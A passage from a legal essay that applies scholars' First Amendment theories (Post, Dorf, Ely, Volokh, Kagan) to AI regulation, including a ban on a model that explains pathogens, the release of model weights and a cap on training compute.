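The *Spence* test, which treats conduct as expressive if it is intended to convey a message that observers would understand, covers too much. As Kagan notes, no court would apply First Amendment scrutiny to a political terrorist's conviction for blowing up the Statue of Liberty, even though everyone would understand the message. The test also covers too little, since many paintings have no particular message.

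Robert Post, then a law professor at Berkeley, made this problem the starting point of *Recuperating First Amendment Doctrine* (1995). He argued that protection depends on social practice. People recognise some media, such as newspapers and film, as ways of exchanging ideas, so an individual film doesn't have to prove that it has a message. The Supreme Court had described film in those terms in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). In *Reconciling Theory and Doctrine in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (2001), Post also complained of the wider doctrine's "flagrantly proliferating and contradictory rules".

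In the pathogen example, the answer to Post's question depends on what the developer releases. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots to discuss politics, illness and homework, so a chatbot has a good claim to be a recognised medium, although Salib's argument that a model's outputs are nobody's speech is a reason to doubt this. If a court accepted the claim, it would have to examine the state's reasons for the ban. A file of weights has a weaker claim because, as Rozenshtein argued, people mainly use weights to run a model. A specialised model that sends genetic sequences directly to a synthesis machine would have almost no claim. Judge Krause's list of factors in the New Jersey gun-file case is close to Post's approach.

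Relying on social practice is risky because practice takes time to form. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court held that showing films was simply a business and that a state could censor them in advance. The Court took 37 years to reverse its position. A rule that protects only established media leaves a new one unprotected while people are still discovering its uses, and language models have been in wide public use for only about four years. A court could reduce this danger by asking what people already do with a new technology, without waiting for it to become as established as newspapers.

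### How much speech is lost

The government can severely burden speech without intending to. In *Incidental Burdens on Fundamental Rights*, Dorf (1996) observes that nearly every government action incidentally burdens some constitutional right. He argues that courts must still take these burdens seriously, but should concentrate on the substantial ones to avoid making government impossible.

In the 2000 encyclopedia entry *Incidental Burdens on Constitutional Rights*, Dorf uses the familiar example of a ban on public fires that stops a protester from burning a flag. The protester can wave a placard instead. Dorf thinks such alternatives make incidental burdens on speech easier to accept than those on religion. A believer whose ritual requires an illegal drug, as in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), usually has no substitute.

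The ban on the text-only model looks like a direct burden even in Dorf's terms, because what the model explains triggers the ban. His argument matters most if the government persuades a judge otherwise. Under *Arcara*, a judge who accepts that a release is non-expressive conduct may stop there. Dorf would have the judge also ask how much expression the public loses. The loss is slight if the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge in a month and release everything else, but if removal is impossible, a few dangerous answers would keep millions of people from using the model to write and study, and the government has much more to justify.

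Judges would disagree about when a burden becomes substantial, for instance whether a 60-day delay qualifies. The approach may also favour the largest companies. A developer with 500 million users can show a heavier burden than one with 5,000, though the smaller company may have something more unusual to say. Dorf could answer that a court should count the loss to each speaker as well as the total. That would help the small developer but give judges more to measure.

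| Scholar | What a court would ask | Answer for the text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Ely | Does the harm depend on people understanding the message? | Yes, so the ban is invalid unless the text is in an unprotected category or the ban passes strict scrutiny |
| Volokh | Does the law apply because of what the words communicate? | Yes, so the government needs strict scrutiny or an openly defined exception |
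| Kagan | How likely is it that hostility to ideas affected the decision? | Unlikely under a fixed, neutral test, so a milder standard is possible |
| Post | Is this a recognised medium for exchanging ideas? | Probably for a chatbot, doubtful for a file of weights |
| Dorf | How much expression does the public lose? | Little if the developer can release the rest of the model, a lot if it can't |

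### Ely and Dorf on the training cap

Ely's question initially favors the government if a training cap is aimed at accidents and theft, because neither harm depends on a message. The court would then weigh the government's interest against the burden, and developers would have little reason to expect to win at that stage. Kagan noted in 1996 that the Supreme Court had never struck down an incidental restriction after reviewing it under intermediate scrutiny, and called the test "peculiarly toothless" in such cases.

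Dorf would want to know what the cap does to people who wish to speak, whatever its purpose. One way to measure the burden is to ask how long a developer who is refused a licence must wait before a permitted run can produce an equally capable model. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as assumed earlier, and the planned run is k times the size of the cap, then

delay in years = log k ÷ log 3

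A run at twice the cap would have to wait seven to eight months, a run at ten times the cap about 2.1 years, and a run at a hundred times the cap about 4.2 years. An approved applicant might wait a month.

A month's delay is hardly a substantial burden, but two years is a long time in this field, and the public would go without whatever the better model could have helped it write. But people could keep using existing models, and the developer could still express its own opinions through fine-tuning, which takes a tiny fraction of the permitted compute. Dorf's emphasis on alternatives therefore helps the government more than one might expect. He would probably accept a cap if officials approved most applications quickly. If they refused nearly all of them, the cap could be a serious problem for him and remain a minor one for Ely, since the refusals would not change the reason for the cap.

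A developer must first persuade the court that training has enough to do with speech for the First Amendment to apply. Campbell (2016), in *Speech-Facilitating Conduct*, points out that the same difficulty arises with recording, campaign contributions and newsgathering, and that scholars have mostly studied these subjects separately. A developer would want the court to treat them as one category, because the tattooing and recording cases are its best authorities. The government would prefer to limit each case to its own subject, so that it protects only a familiar activity with an obvious audience.

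### Two opposite fears

The first fear is that officials will suppress ideas by calling them conduct. Debs's conviction is the clearest example, and Volokh gives less obvious ones, such as family courts that treat a parent's racist or pro-polygamy teaching as harmful behaviour when deciding custody. Eight justices acted on this fear in *Chiles*. With AI, the danger is greatest where a regulator can describe an objection to a model's answers as a concern about product safety. Regulators could apply a term such as "hazardous capability" to a model that explains pathogens, but also to one that explains how to organise an illegal strike.

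The second fear is that without the "conduct" label, nearly every rule on information technology would need special justification. Kagan argued more generally that if courts reviewed every law that incidentally restricts speech, they would have to review almost all laws, and much of that effort would be wasted because most would probably pass. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Sorrell*, and Bhagwat, criticizing the treatment of all information sharing as speech, raised the same worry about data. Computers do everything by storing and sending information, so a lawyer can present a rule on spam filters, payment systems or server passwords as a rule on communication.

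Asking Ely's and Volokh's question removes much of the second fear. The security duty and the identification rule don't depend on what anyone communicates, so neither would face strict scrutiny merely because a court stopped calling it a regulation of conduct. Dorf's approach is riskier here, because a judge who sets a low bar for a substantial burden could subject many ordinary rules to First Amendment scrutiny.

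But the fear is well founded for laws that keep information from people. A leaked medical record hurts the patient because somebody reads it. A credit report sold to the wrong buyer does harm in the same way, as does, in part, technical data sent to a hostile government. On Volokh's account, laws against these disclosures all restrict speech because of what it communicates, so each must either fall within an exception or survive strict scrutiny. Courts could create exceptions one at a time, but *Stevens* discourages new ones. A judge who wants to uphold medical privacy laws and still protect a chatbot's political answers therefore has a practical reason to keep calling some transfers of information conduct, even if the scholars are right that the word explains very little.
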